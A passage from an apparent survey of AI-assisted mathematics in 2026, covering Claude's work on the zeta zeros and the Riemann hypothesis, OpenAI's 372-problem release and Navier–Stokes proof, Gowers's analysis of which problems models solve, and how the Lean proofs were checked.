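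Some of the statements a proof needs may also have no visible connection to the goal. Splitting Fermat's equation into smaller claims about whole numbers would not have led anyone to the modularity of elliptic curves. That statement would have fitted easily into a graph, but only after Frey suggested the link. Prove2Me now has 186 open projects, according to DAPLab, and some have unsolved problems as their goals, including the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a major question about elliptic curves. Posting such a goal is easy, but nobody yet knows which statements its proof would need.

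Chen and colleagues leave it to people to choose what to formalize, divide it into milestones and judge whether a statement means what it should. They consider these matters of human judgment. Agents do the work below that level.

In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, Abramov (2026), who calls himself a "math noob", describes asking Claude to choose an open problem for him and spending a month of free time on it with AI models. John Conway had conjectured 50 years earlier that whenever ab = cd in the omnific integers, a number system that includes infinitely large whole numbers, there are numbers e, f, g and h with a = ef, b = gh, c = eg and d = fh. Among ordinary integers, for example, 6 × 10 = 4 × 15, and e = 2, f = 3, g = 2 and h = 5 give all four factors. Abramov had no published proof to follow, but by the end of the month he had a proof in Lean.

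## How did problems open for decades fall to hours or days of computing?

In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had a plan for proving. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it made the largest advance since 1974 on a related question. Two months later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, which took an average of about three hours of computing each.

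Both efforts used little computing by the standards of AI mathematics. Claude's took 31 million output tokens, whereas the Nvidia system that won olympiad gold in July averaged 118 million tokens on each of its six problems. Nvidia's models were weaker, but the comparison still shows that a problem's age is a poor guide to how much computing it needs.

### A better bound on the zeros of the zeta function

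The Riemann zeta function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of them, apart from one fully understood family, lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane, called the critical line. Mathematicians who could not prove this tried to prove that at least some fixed share of the zeros lies on the line. Atle Selberg showed in 1942 that the share is above zero, Norman Levinson reached one third in 1974, and Brian Conrey reached two fifths in 1989. By 2026 the record was 41.6%, less than two percentage points above Conrey's result, and Claude raised it to 67.2%.

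The work took two sessions, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). In the first, Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. That session used about a thousand agents, according to Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, a history of the project that Claude later wrote from its logs. The agents left a list of 106 ideas that had passed their own tests. About ten days later, the instance of Claude in charge of the second session reread the list and judged every idea on it to be a known theorem in new words, a statement equivalent to the hypothesis, a finite numerical check or nearly a tautology. It used the list only to tell new agents what not to repeat.

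This coordinator did almost no mathematics. It launched sixty subagents, and each saw only a written brief and the files that the brief named. The briefs also demanded a control case, such as a function that resembles the zeta function but breaks the Riemann hypothesis. Any argument that "proved" the hypothesis for the control as well had to contain an error. The history sorts the subagents by what they turned out to be for:

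| Use | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Core ideas of the final proof | 2 |
| Attempts on the hypothesis that led nowhere | 30 |
| Work that helped the paper but not its main proof | 6 |
| Other results and tools | 7 |
| Checking and refereeing | 13 |
| Writing the paper | 1 |
| Searching the literature | 1 |

The proof came from one of the failed attempts. An agent called R4 tried to construct an object whose existence would make the hypothesis true automatically. Within half an hour it ran into an obstruction, because a quantity that needed to be positive everywhere was negative in many places. The coordinator did nothing with this for twelve hours. Then Sumner asked for more ideas, and the coordinator proposed using the obstruction. If each pair of zeros off the line produced one negative direction in a certain space, then a limit on the number of negative directions would also limit the number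 of zeros off the line.

A second agent, E2, received this idea and worked on it alone for three hours and 34 minutes. It found that in the version computable from prime numbers, the count of negative directions is always zero and so carries no information. It then counted positive directions, which the brief had not suggested, and concluded that at least half of the zeros lie on the line. The coordinator at first thought the result was probably wrong. It sent the argument to three referee agents that could not read one another's reports, and one of them found a gap and proposed the repair.

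Sumner then asked for two thirds. Another agent found the necessary inequality in about three hours, including 91 minutes with no visible output, and needed eleven more minutes to apply it. The two agents behind the core ideas worked for under seven hours in total. The final draft was ready about 38 hours after the session began.

### How the counting works

Both versions of the proof use a matrix (a square table of numbers). Every zero up to some height contributes to it, but it can be computed from the primes alone. Let N be the number of those zeros, with a double zero counted twice. A matrix has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, as many as it has rows. The calculation from the primes shows that, up to small errors, the eigenvalues add up to N and their squares add up to 4N/3.

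By a standard inequality, these two totals imply that the number of positive eigenvalues, d, is at least N² divided by 4N/3, which is 3N/4. Each simple (unrepeated) zero on the line accounts for one positive eigenvalue and one of the N zeros. A repeated zero, or a pair off the line, accounts for at least two zeros for each positive eigenvalue. So if s zeros are simple and on the line, s + 2(d − s) is at most N. It follows that s is at least 2d − N, and therefore at least N/2, which is the one-half result.

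The better bound uses the sum of squares more carefully. In simplified form, give every zero or pair of zeros a score:

4 × (sum of its eigenvalues) − 2 × (number of zeros) − (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

A simple zero on the line has eigenvalue 1 and scores 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. A double zero on the line has eigenvalue 2 and scores 8 − 4 − 4 = 0, and a triple zero scores −3. A pair off the line contributes one positive eigenvalue t and one negative eigenvalue −u, so its score is −(t − 2)² − 4u − u², which is never positive. Only simple zeros on the line can therefore raise the total, each by one. The total is 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3, so at least two thirds of the zeros must be simple and on the line. In the real matrix the contributions of different zeros overlap, but the agent's inequality shows that the conclusion still holds. Optimizing one function in the construction lowers 4/3 to about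 1.328, which raises the bound from two thirds to 67.2%. Anthropic's technical note, *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple*, gives the full argument.

Nearly all the ingredients came from people. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced the technique that yields the sum of squares, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh removed that assumption in recent papers. The matrix comes from a construction by André Weil that Enrico Bombieri examined in a 2000 paper. Claude combined the two approaches and saw that zeros off the critical line do not invalidate the count.

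After Claude found the result, its subagents downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already published it. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the proof, and Conrey and Dan Goldston examined the paper. Claude and another Anthropic employee formalized the proof in Lean. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November, showing that every zero lies on the line and ending Claude's record after a little over three months.

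### Ten results in August and 372 in October

OpenAI had made a similar announcement at the start of August. An internal version of its model Astra solved ten problems in fields including group theory, coding theory and quantum complexity. The company said nobody had made progress on the main question in any of these problems for at least a decade. One result was the first non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite permutations cannot approximate. People worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each one in Lean.

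OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost at roughly $2,000. The wording suggests this covers all ten solutions, but Willison (2026) read the figure as a limit for each. He also noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

In October, OpenAI published 722 papers from an internal model that it had given about 4,000 problems, and sorted them into 372 groups, each covering one problem (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the shares that OpenAI claims as full and partial solutions, which readers can use to calculate rates for the whole set of problems.

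| Outcome | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 234 (63% of 372) | 5.9% |
| Solution of a special case | 100 (27%) | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 38 (10%) | 1% |
| No published result | about 3,630 | 91% |

The model therefore solved about one problem in 17. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, the computing equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer setting. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most results came from a single agent given a single prompt. The proof that a strip on each side of the critical line contains no zeros did not follow this procedure and probably took much more computing.

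Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that three hours of this computing uses between one million and 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. If each of the 4,000 problems, including the failures, used as much computing as the average success, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. The failed runs may well have been longer, since a model that finds no proof has no obvious reason to stop early. Even so, each solution cost less than a university would pay for a few months of a researcher's time.

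By October 10, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for new mathematics. Both numbers could still grow, though, because hardly anyone had read the papers yet. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs.

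Leech and colleagues found complete formal proofs in Lean for 42% of the results, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. The rest have only prose arguments. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed across the whole release that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### Why the age of a problem says so little

A problem's age can be misleading. The question behind the zeta bound dates back at least to Selberg's theorem 84 years earlier, but Claude's argument needed Bombieri's paper from 2000 and the recent papers that removed the assumption from Montgomery's technique. The two-thirds bound had therefore been within reach for only a few years. The missing step was also short. A referee agent that had not seen the proof of the key inequality reproved it in two minutes, and the paper uses that proof.

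Specialists may have spent much of the time trying to prove false statements. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could quickly carry out any operation on n quantum bits if it could consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. Most experts expected the answer to be no, but the October release contains a proof that it is yes. Years of trying to prove a false statement can add to a problem's reputation for difficulty, but they are weak evidence of how hard the true statement is to prove.

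People also avoid some problems. Scientific American observed that most serious mathematicians would never attempt the Riemann hypothesis because they would consider it a waste of time. That is sensible for someone with a career to protect, but an AI company loses far less from a failed attempt. Claude's output was similarly pessimistic at first, and Anthropic suggests Claude may have picked this up from its training data. Sumner's contribution was mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

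Some problems are considered open only because nobody has noticed that the answer is already published. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several Erdős problems. He deleted the post after a backlash, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The model had found published solutions that the keeper of the public list did not know about. By May 2026 OpenAI had a new solution to a famous Erdős problem, the 1946 unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* described the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

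The October figures suggest that AI solved important problems more often than others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models mostly solve problems nobody cared about. According to Leech and colleagues, the apparent proofs include 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list ranked by AI systems. Even if OpenAI posed all 500, that is a rate of 18%, about twice the 9% of all posed problems that yielded any result. An AI-made ranking is a weak measure of importance, but the gap is large. Famous problems may be easier for a model in one respect, since people have written more about them.

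Not all the solutions were short. One of the October proofs, which runs to 62 pages, answers Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. The question is whether a single procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no procedure can do this for solutions in whole numbers. They hoped to extend that result to fractions by finding a certain type of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The new proof doesn't use such a formula. It relies on two other new results from the same release. Outsiders had not confirmed either by October 10, and a mistake in either would invalidate the proof as it stands.

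### How models use the specialized literature

Claude's work on the zeta function went well beyond the step or two that Litt had said models add to the literature, and Claude did it largely from memory. The coordinator never went online, and Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), the transcript of E2's run, records no network calls. The coordinator based E2's brief on a theorem of Pontryagin, Krein and Langer about spaces in which some directions are negative. The theorem's name appears in nothing the coordinator or its agents had read during the session.

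The same brief shows the limits of that memory, since it attributed a conjecture, with question marks, to "Yoshida or Bombieri". A model can remember a result well enough to use it without being sure who proved it. The coordinator sensibly had other agents search the literature before it claimed that the result was new.

Another agent in the same session recalculated a standard published table of bounds on how many zeros can lie far from the critical line, and got better bounds on three narrow ranges. It traced the difference to a 1979 lemma that the reference calculation had left out. The referee agents judged this gap to be real but a matter of bookkeeping. A specialist willing to rebuild the entire table could have found it.

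Citations were a weak point of the October papers. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who spent years on one of the conjectures the model proved, complained in messages to her husband, Aaronson, that the citations were often irrelevant and confusing. She also found that the paper named earlier work without explaining why it could be used despite "impossibility results", which are theorems showing that certain methods can never settle a question. An expert reading a claimed proof wants to know at once how it gets around these theorems, since the new idea or the mistake is likely to be there. Moshkovitz had to ask a publicly available model to assemble one of the central claims from pieces scattered across the paper. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

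### Which problems do models solve?

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers tried to characterize the problems that AI systems were solving. He wrote the essay in August, a few days after OpenAI's ten results, and expected it to become outdated quickly. He began with the popular theory that language models are especially good at finding counterexamples. The theory had some support, because most of the famous AI results up to then, including those on unit distances and non-sofic groups, had disproved a general statement by constructing a counterexample.

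Gowers found the theory hard to state. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N such that every odd number above N is a sum of three primes. This is an existence claim in form, but nobody would call N an example, because all the work is in reasoning about the primes rather than in finding N. Whether an example counts as a *counter*example also depends on what people believed before, and Gowers thought that few experts, if any, had strongly believed that all groups were sofic.

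His other case came from Ramsey theory. Suppose every line between n points has one of k colors. If n is large enough, some three points must be joined by lines of a single color. With two colors, the threshold is six points. One of OpenAI's ten results showed that this threshold grows faster than any exponential function of k.

Gowers had once worked on the same question in another form, which asks how few triangle-free networks are needed to cover all the lines between n points. Repeatedly dividing the points into halves takes log₂(n) networks. Dividing them into fifths takes two networks per round, because the lines between five points split into a pentagon and a five-pointed star, and neither contains a triangle. The total is then 2 × log₅(n) networks. For 625 points, dividing into halves takes ten networks and dividing into fifths takes eight. Gowers had looked for still better constructions,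 which he weakly expected to exist, and OpenAI found one.

He suggested that the real pattern lies in how models search. They know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to try many approaches that fail, so they should do best on problems that can be solved by trying many reasonably standard ideas until one works. Experts who studied the AI solutions often told him that the approach was less novel than they had first thought, and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint. He expected people to keep an advantage longer on problems that require digging deeper and deeper until the solution becomes clear.

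To make this more precise, Gowers listed eight ways to find an example. Four of them looked well suited to models:

- trying standard examples one after another
- building an object bit by bit so that it meets an infinite list of easy conditions
- picking an object at random and showing that it probably works
- showing that almost every object of some type works

People seemed to have the advantage with three other methods: leaving the object unspecified and working out from the proof which properties it needs, trying to prove the opposite and seeing where the attempt fails, and repeatedly repairing a failed guess. All three depend on judging whether an attempt is making progress, which Gowers calls having a "nose".

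Such judgment matters more in longer searches. With ten plausible options at every step, a five-step argument has 100,000 possible paths and a ten-step argument has ten billion. A researcher who can rule out seven of the ten options each time has to consider only 243 paths for five steps and about 59,000 for ten. A fast machine can make up for poor judgment on the shorter argument, but it falls far behind on the longer one.

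Gowers's conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro made him doubt that models had this judgment yet. The model often proposed approaches that looked promising until he thought about them, or said it had reduced his question to a narrower one. After this had happened five times with no visible progress, he stopped finding it encouraging. He suggested that the reason may be that published papers contain finished proofs and leave out the dead ends, so the training data include few examples of people judging which direction to pursue.

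### Testing the explanations on the October release

Gowers's doubts about the counterexample theory look justified by the October results, since Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372, or 21%. But models may still be especially good at finding counterexamples. If a counterexample could have settled only 5% of the 4,000 problems, 21% would be a high share, and OpenAI has not published that figure. The count also leaves out other constructions, such as the new algorithm that multiplies very large whole numbers faster than a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The algorithm's advantage is tiny, but it is still relevant because Gowers's question was whether models are good at finding objects that work.

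Search is a somewhat better explanation, but these searches were limited in size. A single agent with up to 20 million tokens can write the equivalent of tens of thousands of pages, enough to try a great many ideas that fail. That is still a small search compared with the 10,000 agents and millions of dollars that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, and far too small to try ten billion paths. So in most of the October cases, either the successful path was short or the model had some ability to choose between directions.

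The zeta project provides evidence for both. Thirty of the sixty agents led nowhere, which is consistent with many tries and a lucky hit. But the agent that found the one-half result started from an obstruction another agent had reported, examined why its own approach had failed, and then turned it around. This is close to two of the methods that Gowers expected people to be better at. Anthropic's account, published two days before his essay, is the most detailed record available of how a model reached a result of this size.

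A third explanation is that models combine results that people had not put together. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier, 2026) sorted the year's AI results into counterexamples and new uses of existing techniques that experts either did not know or had not thought to use. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported in May that systems were still mostly rehashing techniques from the literature. The zeta bound fits this description well, and so does the October proof about the strip beside the critical line, whose paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

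Synthesis is also the most natural explanation for how problems open for decades could be solved in hours. The number of possible pairs of results grows with the square of the number of results, and no person knows more than a small part of the literature. However, the theory is hard to refute, since almost every human proof also combines earlier work. Moshkovitz's impression that the proof she studied invents something completely new is evidence against it in at least one case. Scientific American expected mathematicians to need months to find out how many of the October proofs contain new ideas, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

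Gowers also noted that when a model produces what looks like a deep idea, nobody can be sure that it did not find a similar argument in its training data. He proposed testing which problems weaker models could still solve after developers had partly shielded them from the mathematical literature. He said he would be persuaded by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method unlike anything he had considered and led to a burst of new work.

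### The problems that stayed unsolved

About 94% of the problems in the October release did not get a full solution. This figure depends heavily on the list and the budget, so it is not a reliable measure of how much mathematics remains out of reach. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Harder problems or less computing for each could explain the drop to about 6%. Some of the 4,000 problems may also be impossible to settle as OpenAI posed them.

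As with success rates on long software tasks, the 6% could mean that the model has a small chance on every problem or that it reliably solves a few and never the rest. Results from repeated attempts would distinguish these cases, but OpenAI published only the number of problems attempted, the average computing used and, for ten of the successes, the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. It released nothing comparable about the failures, so readers can't tell which were one lemma short of a proof and which made no progress.

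Outsiders cannot rerun the experiment because the model is not public. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing non-public models on advanced problems, but OpenAI declined, arguing that it needs these tests to develop better tools for science.

The earlier announcements are even harder to interpret because they reported only successes. If the model behind OpenAI's ten August results had succeeded at October's rate, ten full solutions would have required about 170 attempts. The true number could be far smaller or larger, and the correctness of the ten proofs doesn't depend on it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) therefore treats such announcements as an existence proof that AI can contribute to research. To find out how often it can, the group has assembled a collection of open problems, which mathematicians helped it grade by significance. On a shared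 list, failures count as well as successes, and later models can try the problems that earlier ones left unsolved.

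## How much of the longest efforts did people supply?

Most of the proofs that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, so people contributed little to them besides the question. People's share of the year's longest efforts is harder to judge. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays Quanta Magazine's contrast between those October proofs and Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with Claude. Two mathematicians in Madrid began another long effort, on the equations of fluid motion, years before AI systems could help. These efforts are the closest that AI has come to taking part in research programs, and their value as evidence depends on what the people did.

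### A program from Madrid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they always have solutions in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. This is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Its official statement has four versions, and a proof of any one of them settles it. In versions A and B, every smooth flow stays smooth. In C and D, some flow breaks down, and an outside force may act on the fluid if that force is smooth (has derivatives of every order). Without viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), the equations reduce to the simpler Euler equations, and mathematicians often study the two together.

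Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid recalls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that ten years ago nobody believed Navier–Stokes flows could blow up. Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer models to show that an Euler flow in a cylinder blows up if the top and bottom halves start out spinning in opposite directions. Similar computer-assisted methods then became the usual way to attack both the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations.

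In his 2021 dissertation, Córdoba's doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa introduced techniques that need no computer. By 2023 the two had proved that Euler flows can blow up under a force that is not smooth.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, summarized their strategy in September 2026 in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao 2026). He writes the equation abstractly as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the force. The strategy starts with a flow that solves the equation and adds a small, rapidly varying ripple, chosen so that the new flow needs hardly any extra force. It then adds a finer ripple, and so on. If the ripples in the flow are large enough and the corrections to the force are tiny, the flow blows up in the limit while the force stays under control.

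Keeping the force smooth is the hard part, because each derivative multiplies the size of a ripple by its frequency. A ripple of size one millionth and frequency 1,000 has a first derivative of size one thousandth, a second of size 1, and a third of size 1,000. If the finer ripples follow the same rule, the total force has a first derivative but no third. For the force to be smooth, the ripples must shrink faster than any power of their frequency grows. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had achieved this for a simpler equation that describes flow through porous material, but not for Euler or Navier–Stokes.

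### A slow year and a fast month

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked on that gap with Alpöge and several AI models. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of a year, while they worked through the literature and strengthened earlier results. On August 15 they obtained blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the two-dimensional Boussinesq equation, a related model. They confirmed the proof in Lean a week later. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex throughout, and brought in GPT-6 Astra late and only for writing up and auditing the arguments.

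Buckmaster credits the ideas behind this approach to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Quanta Magazine quotes him as saying that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. He describes his work with Alpöge as completing an existing program with a lot of help from models. Tao says they found a variant of the original method that covered all three equations and would probably extend to Navier–Stokes.

Alpöge and Buckmaster did much of their work after the proof existed. Buckmaster called the first version Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, and the two then worked around the clock to understand it and make it readable.

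This is the longest effort in which AI models took part from the start, but the year it took doesn't measure how long a model can pursue an idea, because people chose the program and kept it going through the slow months. The sudden progress in August might reflect stronger models or how much Buckmaster and Alpöge had learned by then. He concluded that a mathematician and a model can now do all of this work in a month.

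### Eighty-eight hours at OpenAI

On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They later traced it to Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had not in fact solved Navier–Stokes. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company responded by putting agents that ran an unreleased model on every open Millennium problem and a few others. Its staff then steered the work in several ways:

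- They gave versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups of agents and versions C and D to others.
- They added easier problems, including whether Euler flows can blow up without any outside force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that they can.
- They then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof.
- They switched to a further trained version of the model when one became available.
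- They used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put these into new prompts.

The agents finished on September 5, 88 hours after the first ones started. They had constructed a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out, speeding up without limit under a smooth force, which proves versions C and D. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean. The successful group had about 10,000 agents. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, more than 4,000 times as many tokens as Claude used for its bound on the zeta zeros. Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

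Buckmaster gives a different account. He says that when he spoke with OpenAI on September 6, its staff initially described a model that had simply received the problem statement. In the same conversations he learned that a whole team had tried several things, starting with the unforced problem, and had used Codex to write the prompt he saw. He doubts that anyone would arrive at a smooth outside force within days from the problem statement alone, since he knew of almost nobody else working that way.

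OpenAI's published account confirms much of this, including the easier problems and the repeated steering. It also offers an explanation for the force, which is that official versions C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem allow one and the company assigned every version to some group. This explanation does not cover where the method came from. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, although Bubeck said the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means.

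The agents had access to a cached copy of the internet, so they could have learned the general approach from public papers. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Either way, people had developed the approach, and the agents made it work for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force.

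These contributions are hard to separate because the paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. In *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous Belgian researcher objects that this hides who supplied the strategy, the intermediate steps and the direction. The August paper on the zeta bound is clearer. It lists Claude as its author and names Sumner as the person who posed the problem and guided the investigation.

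### Blowup without a force

Many experts had always thought of the prize problem as a question about a fluid with no outside force acting on it. Scientific American explained that a proof that depends on such a force might look like a loophole to them, and that it was unclear whether the method could work without one.

Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the force on November 20. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists two results from that day, both produced with heavy use of AI and formalized in Lean. One, written with Matei Coiculescu, is a human-readable proof that unforced Euler flows can blow up. The other proves the same for Navier–Stokes, and *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a 79-page paper.

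The Navier–Stokes proof starts from an approximate solution that a computer finds numerically, and shows that an exact solution lies close to it. The approximate solution is "discretely self-similar", meaning that zooming in by a certain factor as the moment of blowup approaches gives the same picture. Tao calls this one of the expected paths to the result, and it resembles the computer-assisted approach in development since 2013. The models therefore helped to complete a route that specialists already considered promising, about ten weeks after Alpöge and Buckmaster had published their results for the case with a force.

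### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Since his student days, he had hoped to work on the problem decades later, and he had tried to learn every tool that might apply to it. His timeline of the proof, which Claude compiled from their records, runs from October 6 to November 16, just under six weeks. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces the timeline's first entry to a result that OpenAI announced on October 6.

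Alpöge recognized one of OpenAI's arguments as a weak form of Sergei Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method relies on the fact that a polynomial has at most as many zeros as its degree, even if repeated zeros count several times. So if a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes ten times over at every point of a set, the set has at most 100 points. The more times the polynomial vanishes at each point, the better the bound. OpenAI's argument was like a version in which each zero counts only once.

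A polynomial vanishes at least ten times at a point if it and its first nine derivatives are all zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so this method has no obvious equivalent for the primes.

Alpöge's main contribution, by his account, was choosing where to look. He knew of a simpler setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and one of them gave a surprisingly easy proof of an analogue of the hypothesis. He steered the work toward a similar situation in ordinary number theory. By October 20 he had settled on the sum that the final argument uses, a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to a number X.

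In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) singles out one step as Claude's. It uses theta lifts, which turn a highly symmetric function for one group of symmetries into one for another. A chain of lifts can stand in for repeated vanishing, with each lift imitating one more repetition. Claude proposed a chain of length √X for a sum up to X, so a sum up to one million would need about 1,000 lifts. Maier calls this the decisive idea.

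Alpöge says there were tens of such moments and that Claude far outpaced him near the end, where the argument used a theory he knew little about. This is one enthusiastic participant's recollection, and the boundary between his ideas and Claude's may be less clear than he suggests. But he has no obvious reason to understate his part in such a famous proof, and he probably didn't dictate the argument, since he admits he had not mastered much of it.

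The ingredients of the argument came from other people's work. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, says it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

### Checking 17 million lines

The written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code. The code proves the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a family of similar functions called Dirichlet L-functions. It has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files and, by Maier's count, contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

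Outsiders therefore had to check the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. It goes through four criteria that Buzzard had set out eight days before the release:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
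2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves the intended statement. Two independent tools compared the final theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

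The checkers read a plain export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the Lean files could not affect them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate test that Rubinstein ran with Claude Code at the University of Waterloo. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the kind of trick used in September's false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A second kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on.

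On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day, though those checks don't establish whether anyone understands the argument.

### One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

In early December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, produced by AI agents working with a single mathematician. The proof concerns number systems in which whole numbers can factor in more than one way. If we allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). For each such system, a finite group called the class group measures how badly unique factorization fails.

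In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often class groups have various features. One prediction concerns the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields, the number systems built from square roots of negative numbers. In each of these groups, the number of elements that give the identity when five copies are combined is 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5. Cohen and Lenstra predicted that this number averages exactly 2 over all the fields, and that the average is the same for every other odd prime. If only 1 and 5 occurred, a quarter of the fields would have 5 such elements.

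Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the case of the prime 3 in 1971. For 5, nobody could prove that the average stays below some fixed limit, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). The best available bound, Kannan Soundararajan's from 2000, let the average grow roughly like the fourth root of the size of the fields, up to about 1,000 for fields of size one trillion.

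DeepMind's main paper proves in 191 pages that the average is 2. A 70-page companion gives new bounds for the prime 3. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cogentic, a multi-agent system running on Gemini 4, generated the arguments. Cogentic also formalized the main theorems in Lean. *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) notes that DeepMind did not release the code with the papers.

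Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind, was the only human collaborator and guided the agents. Guidance can mean anything from recommending papers to supplying the central idea, so we can infer little from his involvement alone about how far the agents could have gone without him. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a week earlier, Google had posted six papers by the same system that involved no human input beyond the initial prompt. One of them gives a faster proven method for factoring whole numbers than the previous best, from 1992. Those were different problems, though, and nobody has reported running Cogentic on Cohen–Lenstra without Pagano.

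### Five kinds of human contribution

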